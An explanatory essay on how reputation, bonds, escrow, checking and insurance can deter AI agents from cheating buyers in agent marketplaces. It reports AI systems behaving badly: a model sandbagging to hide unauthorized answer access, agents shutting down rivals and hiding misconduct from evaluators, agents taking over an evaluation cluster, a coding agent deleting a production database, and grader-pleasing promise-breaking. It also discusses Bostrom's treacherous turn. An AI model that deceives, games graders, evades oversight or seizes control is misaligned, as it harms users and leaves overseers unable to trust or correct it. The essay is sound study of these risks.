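Even a verified payment doesn't prove the customer is independent. An operator can have a false customer pay 5 to its own supplier and send the money back, losing only the transaction fees. If the market takes a 5% commission, each false purchase costs 0.25. The supplier with 100 complaints would have to spend 63 to repair its score, but a newcomer could still buy its two good reports for 0.50.

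Proof of payment works better against false complaints. An attacker would have to buy something from a rival at full price before posting a complaint about it. If the rival earns 2 on each sale, that profit offsets some of the damage.

### Counting people instead of wallets

A market could also limit the influence of each person or company, however many wallets it controls. The researchers suggest grouping reviewers by shared funding or by a verified identity. Funding is easy to use because it is already public, but attackers would soon learn to hide it. Customers of the same exchange might also have to share one vote because their wallets are funded from the same source.

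Proof of personhood verifies that each identity belongs to a different human, ideally without revealing who it is. Friedman and Resnick's masked certificates, which give each person one trusted name per market, could do this. If each person's agents share one vote, an operator can't gain influence by starting more agents. But the operator can still borrow other people's credentials, and the less that costs, the weaker the protection. Whoever issues the credentials is also the kind of authority that Douceur argues is necessary.

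Any such system should protect reviewers' privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can list all the reviews a customer has given an agent in ERC-8004, and could infer a trading strategy from them. Filtering out false reviewers makes this worse if it requires customers to identify themselves. ACTA proposes anonymous credentials as a solution.

For the 159 agents with reviews on both the BSC and Base blockchains, the researchers found no correlation between the two scores (0.05). *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a way to link an agent's identities across blockchains and keep a penalty in force even if the owner later breaks the link, which would make a bad record harder to escape. But until false reviews become more expensive, combining scores would also let an attacker buy a reputation on the cheapest blockchain and use it on the others.

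### AgentValve

Some newer proposals replace public scores with personal trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8107* would let an agent endorse other agents, or refuse to rely on one regardless of who else endorses it. AgentValve goes further and applies flow limits to payments.

In AgentValve, a buyer can pay a supplier only if a path of trusted links connects them and has enough unused capacity. It can also split a payment over several paths. Suppose a buyer pays 5 through Q. The supplier gets the money at once, and AgentValve sets aside 5 of the capacity on each link of the path, so that no other payment can use it at the same time. What happens next depends on the buyer's report:

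- After a good report, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer gets a direct link to the supplier with an additional limit of 5.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the capacity just becomes available again.
- After a bad report, the capacity is gone for good.

The first links come from trust roots, a set of agents that everyone must assume to be honest. A new supplier can buy a limit of 5 from a trust root by paying a non-refundable fee of 5. If it then cheats a buyer out of 5, it has gained nothing, and splitting the fee among many identities doesn't help. The fee is another form of newcomer dues, which honest newcomers also have to pay.

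Zhang and colleagues prove that the most honest buyers could lose to dishonest suppliers at any moment is the combined limits on the links from honest to dishonest agents. In their test, the possible loss stayed the same with up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, which based the permitted payment on the number or total value of good reports, it grew 10,000-fold. These results follow directly from how the rules work, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements them correctly.

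A malicious buyer could damage the network with false complaints, since each one destroys capacity along a whole path. To reach honest agents, it must first buy from them and report that it was satisfied. If paths have up to ten links, it can destroy at most 9 units of capacity between honest agents for every unit it has paid them. That is still a lot of damage, especially since the attacker also receives the goods it paid for. It could also block capacity without complaining, by letting each payment wait until the deadline and then making another.

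The larger practical problem is that few agents are connected yet. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and it had only 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. Of the 100 possible payments they sampled, 44 were too large for the network's capacity, whatever path they took, and at most 50 went through under the settings tested. In artificial networks with six links per agent, 98–100% of payments went through if each could use two or more paths of up to ten links.

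The Ethereum data also suggests that many buyers may not need strangers' opinions. The 1,628 pairs made 12,527 payments, and 87% of these followed an earlier payment from the same payer to the same recipient. A buyer that returns to the same supplier can rely on its own experience, which fake reviewers cannot change.

AgentValve would also be expensive for small purchases. On Ethereum, processing a payment over a single link costs about $0.04–$0.21, while the average agent payment in Anduin's records was about $0.09.

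Zhang and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers the possible loss at one moment, not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't notice junk before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the supplier can use it to cheat again. A supplier can also raise its limit without inventing reviewers, by doing good work. After twenty clean deliveries at 5 each, all with good reports, the buyer's direct limit for it has grown by 100. The supplier could then accept a single order for 100 and send junk.

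## Why can a long honest record end in one large betrayal?

Filling that order for 100 honestly would cost the supplier 60 and leave it a profit of 40. If it sends junk, it keeps the full 100, which is 60 more. At δ = 0.9 its reputation is worth only 18, so it sends junk, although the same reputation kept it honest through twenty orders worth 5 each. The largest one-off order it would still fill honestly is 30, where the extra gain from cheating is exactly 18.

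Reputation fails to deter cheating when one order is much bigger than the ones the supplier expects to follow, not whenever an order is large. If the buyer ordered 100 worth of data every week, the supplier's future profits would also be twenty times as large, and it would be risking 360 to gain 60 by cheating.

### How long a future would be enough?

Suppose the buyer now lets the supplier work directly on its customer database, and a competitor would pay 1,000 for a copy. The supplier will refuse only if its reputation is worth at least 1,000. With a profit of 2 a week, this requires a δ of at least 500/501, or about 0.998. The supplier must therefore expect at least 500 more weeks of business, which is nearly ten years.

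Over periods this long, the lower value of later profits also starts to matter. At 5% annual interest, a guaranteed profit of 2 a week forever is worth only about 2,130 today. If the competitor offered 3,000, no contract could be long enough to keep the supplier honest.

More customers would make the reputation more valuable. At δ = 0.9, a supplier with 56 buyers would lose slightly more than 1,000 if they all left after a theft. But by then it might have access to 56 databases and could copy them all on the same day.

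### How a good record attracts temptation

As in Gatta and colleagues' model, buyers entrust the most to the suppliers with the best records, so those suppliers face the greatest temptations. The stakes can also grow within a single relationship. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models two parties that communicate repeatedly, one of which privately knows how far their interests conflict. If the conflict could be large, the stakes increase over time in the equilibria that serve the parties best.

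Starting small limits what a buyer can lose early on, but a dishonest partner can wait for the stakes to rise. The economist Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, one party must decide whether to trust another that may be a friend or an enemy, and it can learn about the other's reliability only from its actions. An enemy therefore has a reason to provide accurate information or useful services, as a friend would, until it can gain more by betraying the trust it has earned. Sobel also uses the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, since even an enemy may be a good partner for years.

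Trial orders are a good way to find incompetent suppliers but a poor way to find patient, dishonest ones. Suppose a buyer tests a supplier with an order for 5 before placing a final order for 100. An opportunist that sends junk straight away earns 5. If it fills the trial order honestly, it earns 2 and has a 90% chance of getting the final order, so it can expect 92. It would still earn more by passing the trial if the final order were also for 5. It would cheat on the trial only if the final order were worth less than about 3.33, and then the buyer would have little to protect.

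The hope of a large prize can even make an opportunist behave better. Suppose that each week it has a 1% chance of getting an opportunity to steal 1,000 and disappear. At δ = 0.9, its future in the business is then worth about 99 instead of 18, so it will turn down some smaller thefts that a supplier without that hope would commit. Since these relationships last only ten weeks on average, about 9% of the opportunists ever get their chance, and the rest close down with perfect records.

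### Stakes, capability and time

An agent that has always been honest can start to cheat because it has more to gain, has become more capable, or has less time left. Each of these changes breaks the honesty condition, but they differ in who could have noticed them beforehand.

| What changes | Example | Effect at δ = 0.9 | Who might know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The buyer places a single order for 100 | The extra gain from cheating rises from 3 to 60 | The buyer, which chose the size of the order |
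| Capability | A new model produces junk that the buyer detects only one time in ten | The supplier risks 1.8 instead of 18 | The supplier's operator, or nobody |
| Time left | The supplier learns that it will shut down after Friday's delivery | Its reputation value falls from 18 to 0 | Whoever decided on the shutdown |

A buyer has the most control over the stakes, but it may never hear about a supplier's new capability, which the supplier has good reason to hide. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) studies a spy that may have secretly gained the ability to read a target's messages. In each round, the target can send a true message, which is useful to it but would also help a spy, or a misleading one. If the spy acts on what it reads, it reveals that it can read the messages. If it does nothing, the target becomes less suspicious and sends more true messages, so the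 spy has more to gain by acting later.

For example, suppose the target thinks there is a 50% chance that the spy is listening, and that by sending a misleading message it loses a fifth of the most it can lose when the spy acts correctly. Bils and colleagues prove bounds that put the target's estimate below 38% after one quiet round, 22% after two and 3% after three. Once the estimate is 20% or less, the target sends only true messages, and a spy that is still listening strikes for certain.

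The quiet rounds before that point reduce suspicion but don't prove anything. A quiet round after it does clear the spy, because a spy who was listening would have acted. This contrasts with the weekly datasets. Restraint is strong evidence of honesty only when the temptation was as large as it will ever be, since a dishonest agent might otherwise be waiting for something better.

In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. In one version of the chain-store game, for example, a chain that gives way to a rival may lose its market. In standard theory, a sufficiently patient player can profit from building a reputation, because the early rounds spent building it hardly matter in the long run. Luo shows that if the game may end early, a reputation can be useless even to an extremely patient player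 whose every action is visible.

In the dataset example, suppose some buyers begin to doubt the supplier and prepare to replace it. If this raises the weekly chance of losing them from 10% to 50%, δ falls to 0.5 and the supplier's reputation with them is worth only 2. It can gain 3 by sending junk, so the buyers' precautions have given it a reason to cheat.

Luo finds two conditions that together make a player's reputation valuable again. First, the game must be likely enough to continue that good conduct is worthwhile in at least one equilibrium. Second, the other players must respond the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the player's type. If their responses can vary for reasons unrelated to those beliefs, the player may earn no more than the minimum it can guarantee itself, even when the game is likely to continue.

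### The treacherous turn

In the examples so far, the victims of a betrayal can still complain and take their business elsewhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case, the treacherous turn, in *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals cooperates while it is weak, because they could shut it down or change it if it didn't. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at behaving well. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it takes control without warning and pursues its own goals.

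Bostrom's agent differs from an ordinary cheat because its betrayal also removes those who could punish it. Let r be the probability that others can still punish an agent after it betrays them. The honesty condition becomes

extra gain ≤ r × δ/(1−δ) × profit lost per round.

This condition has the same form as the one for junk that may go unnoticed, although here everybody may notice the betrayal. If r is 0, the right-hand side is 0 whatever δ is. In theory, a δ of 0.998 would protect the customer database, but no future is long enough to deter an agent that has nothing to fear from anyone. Bostrom's agent ends the game itself and keeps what it has gained, whereas the long-lived player in Luo's model loses everything when the game ends.

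Bostrom also explains how a good record could mislead people about such a system. He imagines years of experience with driverless vehicles and other machines in which the smarter ones have fewer accidents, so people conclude that more intelligence makes AI safer. That conclusion would be sound for accidents, which happen because a system isn't capable enough, but it would give them little reason to trust a system that behaves well because it can't yet get away with behaving badly.

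An agent that sells cleaned datasets could hardly take over the world, but it could carry out a small version of the same move. If the buyer has given it server access, it might delete the delivery log and the evidence of what it stole, or use the buyer's account to post a glowing review.

### What can a clean record prove?

If a supplier's failures are independent accidents and each delivery fails with probability p, the chance of n clean deliveries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. A buyer that has seen n deliveries, all clean, can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

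| Clean deliveries in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one delivery a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5 months |
| 100 | 3% | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 19 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

Twenty clean weeks are enough evidence for ordinary orders, where the buyer breaks even at a failure rate of 2/7, or about 29%, but not for work in which one failure in a thousand would be unacceptable. A thousand copies of the agent could complete 3,000 deliveries in three weeks, but because copies share flaws, these would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

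The calculation is valid only if the next job resembles the past ones and is equally likely to go wrong, so it does not work for an agent that chooses when to fail. An opportunistic supplier sends clean data for an order worth 5 because the order is small. The buyer could watch a million such deliveries without learning what the supplier would do with a database worth 1,000.

Suppose 10% of suppliers are opportunists waiting for a large prize, and until then they deliver as reliably as the rest. The chance that a supplier is an opportunist is still 10% after 20 clean deliveries, and even after 2,000. The record helps only if opportunists sometimes give themselves away. If they do so in 1% of deliveries and honest suppliers never fail, the chance falls to 3.9% after 100 clean deliveries and 0.5% after 300.

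That could change the buyer's decision. Suppose the buyer gains 40 if an honest supplier cleans the database and loses 1,000 if an opportunist steals it. The buyer should then grant access only if the chance of an opportunist is below about 3.8%. If opportunists never slip, it should refuse no matter how long the record is. If they slip 1% of the time, slightly more than 100 clean deliveries are enough to justify access. The right decision therefore depends heavily on whether real AI agents are as patient and careful as the ones in these models.

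### Do AI agents have stable dispositions?

An agent may not weigh each opportunity to betray. Its developer may have trained it to be honest, and that training may hold however much is at stake. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be like this, since they kept cooperating in games where a self-interested player would have defected. If such a disposition is stable, a record of small deliveries is good evidence about large ones.

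A long record may come from a different stable disposition than the one it suggests. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both models behave identically, so their records are the same.

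Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

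They ran this test on two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

With further training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted. In tests with harmless choices of coding style, it also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Højmark and colleagues had checked the method on three versions of another model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

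A supplier agent with this disposition might send clean data for years because it believes its rating depends on doing so. If it learned that the rating software checks only a file's format, it might start sending well-formatted junk. Its record would give no warning, because its past deliveries would look the same as an honest agent's.

The experiment doesn't show that models wait for a large prize before they cheat. A model that wants a high score on every task has no reason to pass up a small chance to cheat, so it should betray its partners often and early. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this kind of model from one that satisfies graders to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The second kind would have no reason to keep satisfying graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about, which is the pattern Bostrom describes. Their method can't distinguish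 the two, because both respond to what they think the grader rewards. The tested versions of o3 also hadn't received the safety training that a released model gets, and o3 is no longer a recent model.

### Is the chance real?

An opportunist might also hold back because it suspects a trap. Suppose the supplier thinks the database may be a decoy. Stealing a real database would gain it 1,000, but stealing a decoy would bring no money and still destroy a reputation worth 18. It should steal unless it is more than 98% sure the database is a decoy. For the order of 100, where it can gain only 60, a 70% suspicion is enough to stop it. Suspicion therefore deters theft or cheating best when the temptation is moderate, unless the agent has much more to lose than its customers do.

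It is also hard to keep an agent unsure whether it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models get better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. A test that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obvious to the next. An agent that can recognise tests will behave well during them and know when it can safely misbehave.

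So far, models that think about tests haven't always behaved better when they suspected one. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the gap seems to come from what a model believes a test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing them.

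Doubt about whether a situation is real can cause harm as well as prevent it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An agent that thinks its situation is simulated may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. This suggests that such accidents are rare, but like any clean record, it can't rule out that a model would behave differently when more is at stake.

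### Early and clumsy betrayals

Bostrom's agent waits to betray until it can succeed. Real agents may be less disciplined, and many will try to cheat before they are good at it. If they do, developers and customers should see many small, failed betrayals before a large successful one, which would make the record informative again.

There have been many such failures in 2026. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model got the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. The model was trying to conceal what it had done, but it had written its plan where researchers could read it.

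In another example, Anthropic had several Claude agents share a workspace and compete for resources and ratings, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. In some cases, agents also hid their own misconduct from the evaluation or made another agent's rating worse. This shows that a current model can attack both a competitor and the reputation system, and that it did so where its developers could catch it. Because these controlled experiments set out to provoke bad behaviour, they don't measure how often it would happen in a market.

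The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses a larger example in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted AI takeover would follow nearly the same course. The main differences were that these agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

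Such incidents give people time to react, but the reaction can make later betrayals harder to spot. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. In the dataset example, suppose that penalties lead opportunists to give themselves away in 0.1% of deliveries instead of 1%. After 300 clean deliveries, the chance that a supplier is an opportunist is 7.6% instead of 0.5%. At that risk, the buyer should no longer grant access to the database, even though the records look better than before.

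Customers can produce the same effect without training anything. If they drop every agent they catch cheating, they remove the careless cheats first. The remaining agents are either honest or careful cheats, and customers can't tell which from a clean record.

### Safe because it is honest, or because it is weak?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Like any argument from a track record, this one is weak if the earlier models behaved well only because they had fewer opportunities to misbehave. The report also gives other evidence, including direct tests of the models' alignment, and argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably can't do much harm in secret. It lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger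 than Anthropic believes and that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They relied much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on evidence that the models had good intentions. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

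A buyer can rely on an honest supplier even after giving it access to the database. But if the supplier is safe only because it doesn't know how to copy the database without being caught, the buyer is protected only until the operator installs a better model.

Limited capability may not reassure anyone for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the risk that AI systems could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A model that can do advanced research on AI systems is more likely to find ways around their safeguards, though research ability isn't the same as the ability to betray someone undetected.

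As models' capabilities stop being a reason for confidence, trust will depend more on directly assessing what models are disposed to do. In a blog post on such assessments, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was unsure whether current techniques could reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now. Buyers have far less access to an agent than its developer does, so they are less able to tell whether it is honest or waiting for a chance to betray them.

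## What can limit the damage when reputation is not enough?

A buyer that can't tell an honest supplier from a patient cheat can still arrange the deal so that cheating doesn't pay, or so that it loses little if it guesses wrong. The honesty condition shows where it can intervene:

extra gain ≤ q × (reputation value + anything else the supplier would lose).

The buyer can reduce what the supplier could gain, raise the chance q that it notices cheating, or give the supplier more to lose.

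### Exposure limits

At δ = 0.9 the supplier's reputation is worth 18, so a buyer that notices every betrayal is safe as long as the supplier cannot gain more than an extra 18 by cheating. If the buyer notices only half of them, the limit falls to 9.

A buyer can often stay below the limit by splitting a job into smaller orders. A supplier could gain an extra 60 by cheating on an order for 100. If the buyer places four weekly orders for 25 instead, the supplier can gain only an extra 15 by cheating on any one of them, so it will fill all four honestly, provided that the usual weekly orders continue afterwards. The buyer waits three weeks longer for the last of its data.

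Sending data in small batches doesn't protect the customer database that a competitor would buy for 1,000. Suppose it has 10,000 records, each worth 0.10 to the competitor, and the buyer sends the supplier 150 of them a week. One batch is worth only 15, but the supplier can keep a copy of every batch and sell the whole database after 67 weeks. A limit on information therefore has to cover everything the supplier has ever seen. The buyer would do better to run the supplier's program on its own computers, without internet access, so that no copy can leave.

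Somebody also has to enforce the limit. AgentValve builds limits into the payment system. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that depend on an agent's certification tier but leaves the choice of enforcement mechanism to later work. One mechanism it suggests is a deposit of computing credits that an agent forfeits when it drops a tier.

### Starting small

A buyer can also start with small orders and raise the limit as the supplier proves reliable. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly choose the stakes of their relationship. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

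How well this screens out cheats depends on their patience. Suppose the buyer's first order is for 5 and each later order is a quarter larger than the one before, until orders reach 100 after about three months. Two opportunists apply, and both can clean the data at a cost of 60% of the price. One expects to close soon and has a δ of 0.4, while the other has a δ of 0.9.

The impatient opportunist earns 5 by sending junk at once. If it delivers honestly this week and cheats next week, it earns 2 now and 6.25 later, which it values at 4.5 in total. It therefore cheats at once, and the buyer gets rid of it after losing 5. The patient opportunist values the same plan at 7.6, so it delivers clean data this week. It keeps doing so even when orders level off at 100, because cheating would then gain it only an extra 60 and lose it a reputation worth 360. If the buyer now trusts it with the database,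 it takes the 1,000, because that is more than its reputation is worth.

Raising the stakes more slowly would not expose the patient opportunist, because it makes a profit while it waits. It would cheat this week instead of waiting until next week only if orders shrank by more than a third every week.

Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, an exploratory draft, analyses a cheat that is easier to draw out because it loses money on honest work. Every round of pretending costs it something, so it waits only if the stakes are growing fast enough. At δ = 0.9, Kreps's formula gives these limits:

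| Gain from cheating, as a multiple of the loss from honest work | Cheat strikes at once if stakes grow by less than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 48% a round |
| 10 | 22% a round |
| 100 | 12% a round |

If the buyer may face any of the three, its best schedule raises the stakes quickly at first and more slowly later, because the greediest cheats will keep waiting to cheat unless the stakes grow slowly. If there is any chance that the partner is good, the buyer has a positive expected payoff as long as it starts small enough.

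A buyer could pay less than the work costs during the trial, so that waiting it out would be expensive for opportunists too. Honest newcomers would bear the same loss, as they do with other newcomer dues.

Kreps's result also requires the buyer to stick to its schedule. Once most cheats should have revealed themselves, the buyer would like to jump to full stakes, but a cheat that foresees the jump will wait for it. Kreps suggests that a party with many partners might keep to its schedule to protect its reputation for doing so, but admits that readers may doubt this. The same difficulty appears in Watson's work. Good and bad partners separate quickly in the efficient equilibria, unlike in *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), where the partners' arrangement has to survive their chances to renegotiate it.

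### Bonds

A bond is money that the supplier deposits in advance and forfeits if it cheats and somebody can show it. To deter a theft, the bond must be at least

gain / q − reputation value.

If a seller could gain 1,000 by stealing and would lose a reputation worth 18 if caught, a bond of 982 is enough to remove the incentive to steal when detection is certain. If the buyer would notice the theft only half the time, the bond has to be 1,982.

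The supplier could have earned interest on the money locked up in the bond. At 5% a year, a bond of 982 costs it about 0.94 a week, almost half of its weekly profit of 2. The supplier then has less profit to lose, so its reputation is worth less and the bond must be slightly larger, about 991. At q = 0.5, the bond must be about 1,999 and costs 1.92 a week. The supplier's profit falls to 0.08 a week and its reputation is worth only 0.70, so the bond has almost entirely replaced the reputation. The supplier would presumably ask for a higher price, so the buyer would pay for much of its own protection.

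Bonds can be much cheaper when the temptation to cheat is only slightly too large. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, an agent that handles 100 units of customers' money per round gains 65.5 by cheating and starting again, compared with 60 by staying honest. If it must post a bond of 10, which costs it 3% a round in lost returns, honesty is worth 57. Cheating is worth only 55.5 because the agent would lose the bond, so it stays honest.

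In the same model, a bond that grows with the money an agent handles makes each extra customer less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into earning a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying interest on bonds, or accepting as bonds assets that the agent has little other use for. A market's own token might qualify, but it could lose its value just when a large fraud comes to light.

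### Escrow

With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the work has passed inspection. In the weekly purchase, the buyer gets its 5 back if it finds junk before the release date. A supplier that sends junk then earns 5 only when the buyer misses it, while an honest one earns 2 for certain. If the buyer catches at least 60% of junk in time, sending junk earns no more on average than honest work, even if the two will never deal again and the supplier has no reputation.

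Escrow protects only the money held in it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates jobs where the customer risks only the fee, such as writing a report, from jobs where the agent controls the customer's money before anyone can check the result, such as trading. For jobs like trading, the paper proposes keeping the fee in escrow and adding an underwriter, a firm that promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. The underwriter charges a premium and may demand collateral from the agent's provider before the agent gets access to the money. Cleaning the customer database belongs in the second group, because the supplier can copy the data long before the buyer inspects the work.

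### Who decides whether an agent cheated?

A buyer could accept clean data, call it junk and demand its money back, so both escrow and bonds need a judge. ERC-8183, an Ethereum proposal from February 2026 that Gatta and colleagues describe, gives this job to an evaluator, who decides whether the payment goes to the provider or back to the client. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives it to regulators, whose software examines signed records and can take an agent's deposit or revoke its permissions.

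Large bonds require very accurate judges. If a judge wrongly takes a bond of 982 from an honest supplier once in 500 weeks, the supplier loses 1.96 a week on average, nearly all its profit. Paying the forfeited bond to the buyer compensates a cheated buyer and rewards it for reporting, but also gives a dishonest buyer a chance to gain 982 by inventing a complaint.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tries to replace judgement with fixed rules. An agent's provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as never emailing anyone outside a list, and deposits a reserve to back it. Software records the agent's tool calls and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log after each one, so nobody can later change the log undetected. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a small bond. The provider then has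 three days to give the log to an independent verifier, and loses automatically if it doesn't or if the log fails to match the fingerprints.

The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks:

| | Original logs | More structured logs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with violations where the system found one | 63.6% | 79.8% |
| Runs without violations that it wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 7.4% |

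At a detection rate of 63.6%, deterring a theft worth 1,000 would take a bond of about 1,554. A deliberate cheat would probably be caught less often than this, because it could choose a violation that the logs don't show. For example, the system can check whether a user approved a command but not what the command did. False alarms would also cost an honest supplier an average of 66 per run if customers could claim 982 for each run wrongly flagged. But suppliers choose their own promises, so they could limit this loss by promising only to follow rules that rarely cause false alarms.

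A provider could also empty the reserve itself. If it knows how to make its own agent break a promise, it can pose as a customer and file claims until nothing is left for real victims. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone would see the empty reserve, so a provider could do this only once and would lose its reputation. The reserve therefore still depends on the reputation it was meant to supplement, and may not be safe if it is worth more to the provider than that reputation.

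### Checking less often once trust is established

Checking raises q, but it takes time and money. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, define trust as the decision to check less. They had in mind people who use sales chatbots and virtual assistants and can't easily tell whose interests the software serves.

In the model, pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each per round, a lone defector earns 2 while its partner loses 1, and two defectors earn nothing. Checking what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A tit-for-tat player checks every round. A trusting player starts with tit-for-tat, but once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player always cooperates and checks only one round in four, chosen at random. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.

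Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each. Two trusting players earn about 46.3, because they save most of the cost of checking.

Han and colleagues also include a strategy that exploits this trust by cooperating until it has gained its partner's trust and defecting from then on. Against a trusting player that checks one round in four, its defection goes undetected for about four rounds, and it ends up with only 10.3. If the trusting player checked one round in 50, betrayal would earn about 64, compared with 49 for mutual trust. With these payoffs, betrayal becomes the better choice when checks are rarer than about one round in 29.

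These strategies then competed with tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection in a population of 100, where players tended to copy those who earned more. Trusting players were the most common type when a check cost less than about 0.3. At higher costs, unconditional defectors became the most common type, but players still cooperated more than in populations without the two trust-based strategies.

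Trust did best in long relationships with moderate stakes. When the stakes were tiny, the gains from cooperation were too small to justify checking. When the stakes were huge and the game lasted only 20 rounds on average, players that waited to betray dominated. In longer games, trust survived even at high stakes because the gains from many rounds of cooperation made up for the large losses from a few betrayals.

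An intermediate checking rate worked best, because frequent checking wasted money and infrequent checking let the patient defectors exploit players. Where checking was cheap, careless trust reduced cooperation below the level that tit-for-tat achieved without such trust.

In the model, the defector knows exactly when its partner stops checking every round. A buyer can keep that threshold secret, so betrayal may be harder in practice. But the model also holds the stakes constant within a relationship, so it leaves out the seller that behaves well until it gets a single large order worth cheating on. To deter this, a buyer can check larger orders more often. At δ = 0.9, it has to check one in six of the usual orders for 5, two in three orders for 20, and every order for 30. Above 30, even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating.

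Bonds and checks can partly replace each other. If the supplier posted a bond of 42, it would have 60 to lose in total, so the buyer would need to check only one ordinary order in 20.

### Liability of the principal

If the supplier's principal is a known company, the buyer can also sue for damages. The two could agree on the damages in advance. If the supplier had to pay the buyer 7 for every junk delivery, the buyer would earn 2 whatever it received, and the supplier would lose 2 by cheating. Kreps notes that a cheat either refuses to sign such a contract or pays the damages. The contracts in CoopEval worked in much the same way, except that the simulation collected the money.

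Contracts often limit what customers can recover. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 both cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions, according to Hua and colleagues. Under such a cap, a supplier that charges 5 a week would owe at most 260. Adding the value of its reputation brings its possible loss to 278, far too little to deter a theft worth 1,000 unless an exception applies. Some customers have had to rely on a supplier's goodwill. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund.

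Reputation is better suited to small losses and liability to larger ones. Nobody will sue over a dataset that cost 5, but the prospect of losing a customer is enough to deter that kind of cheating. A lawsuit over 1,000 may be worthwhile, but only if the company can be found and can pay.

### Insurance

Insurance can pay a victim whose supplier is bankrupt. However, a supplier whose insurer pays for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them, so the insurer has to monitor suppliers or charge careless ones more.

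Few insurers do this for AI agents yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk falls under older policies, such as those for cyberattacks and professional errors, which neither mention AI nor exclude it and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

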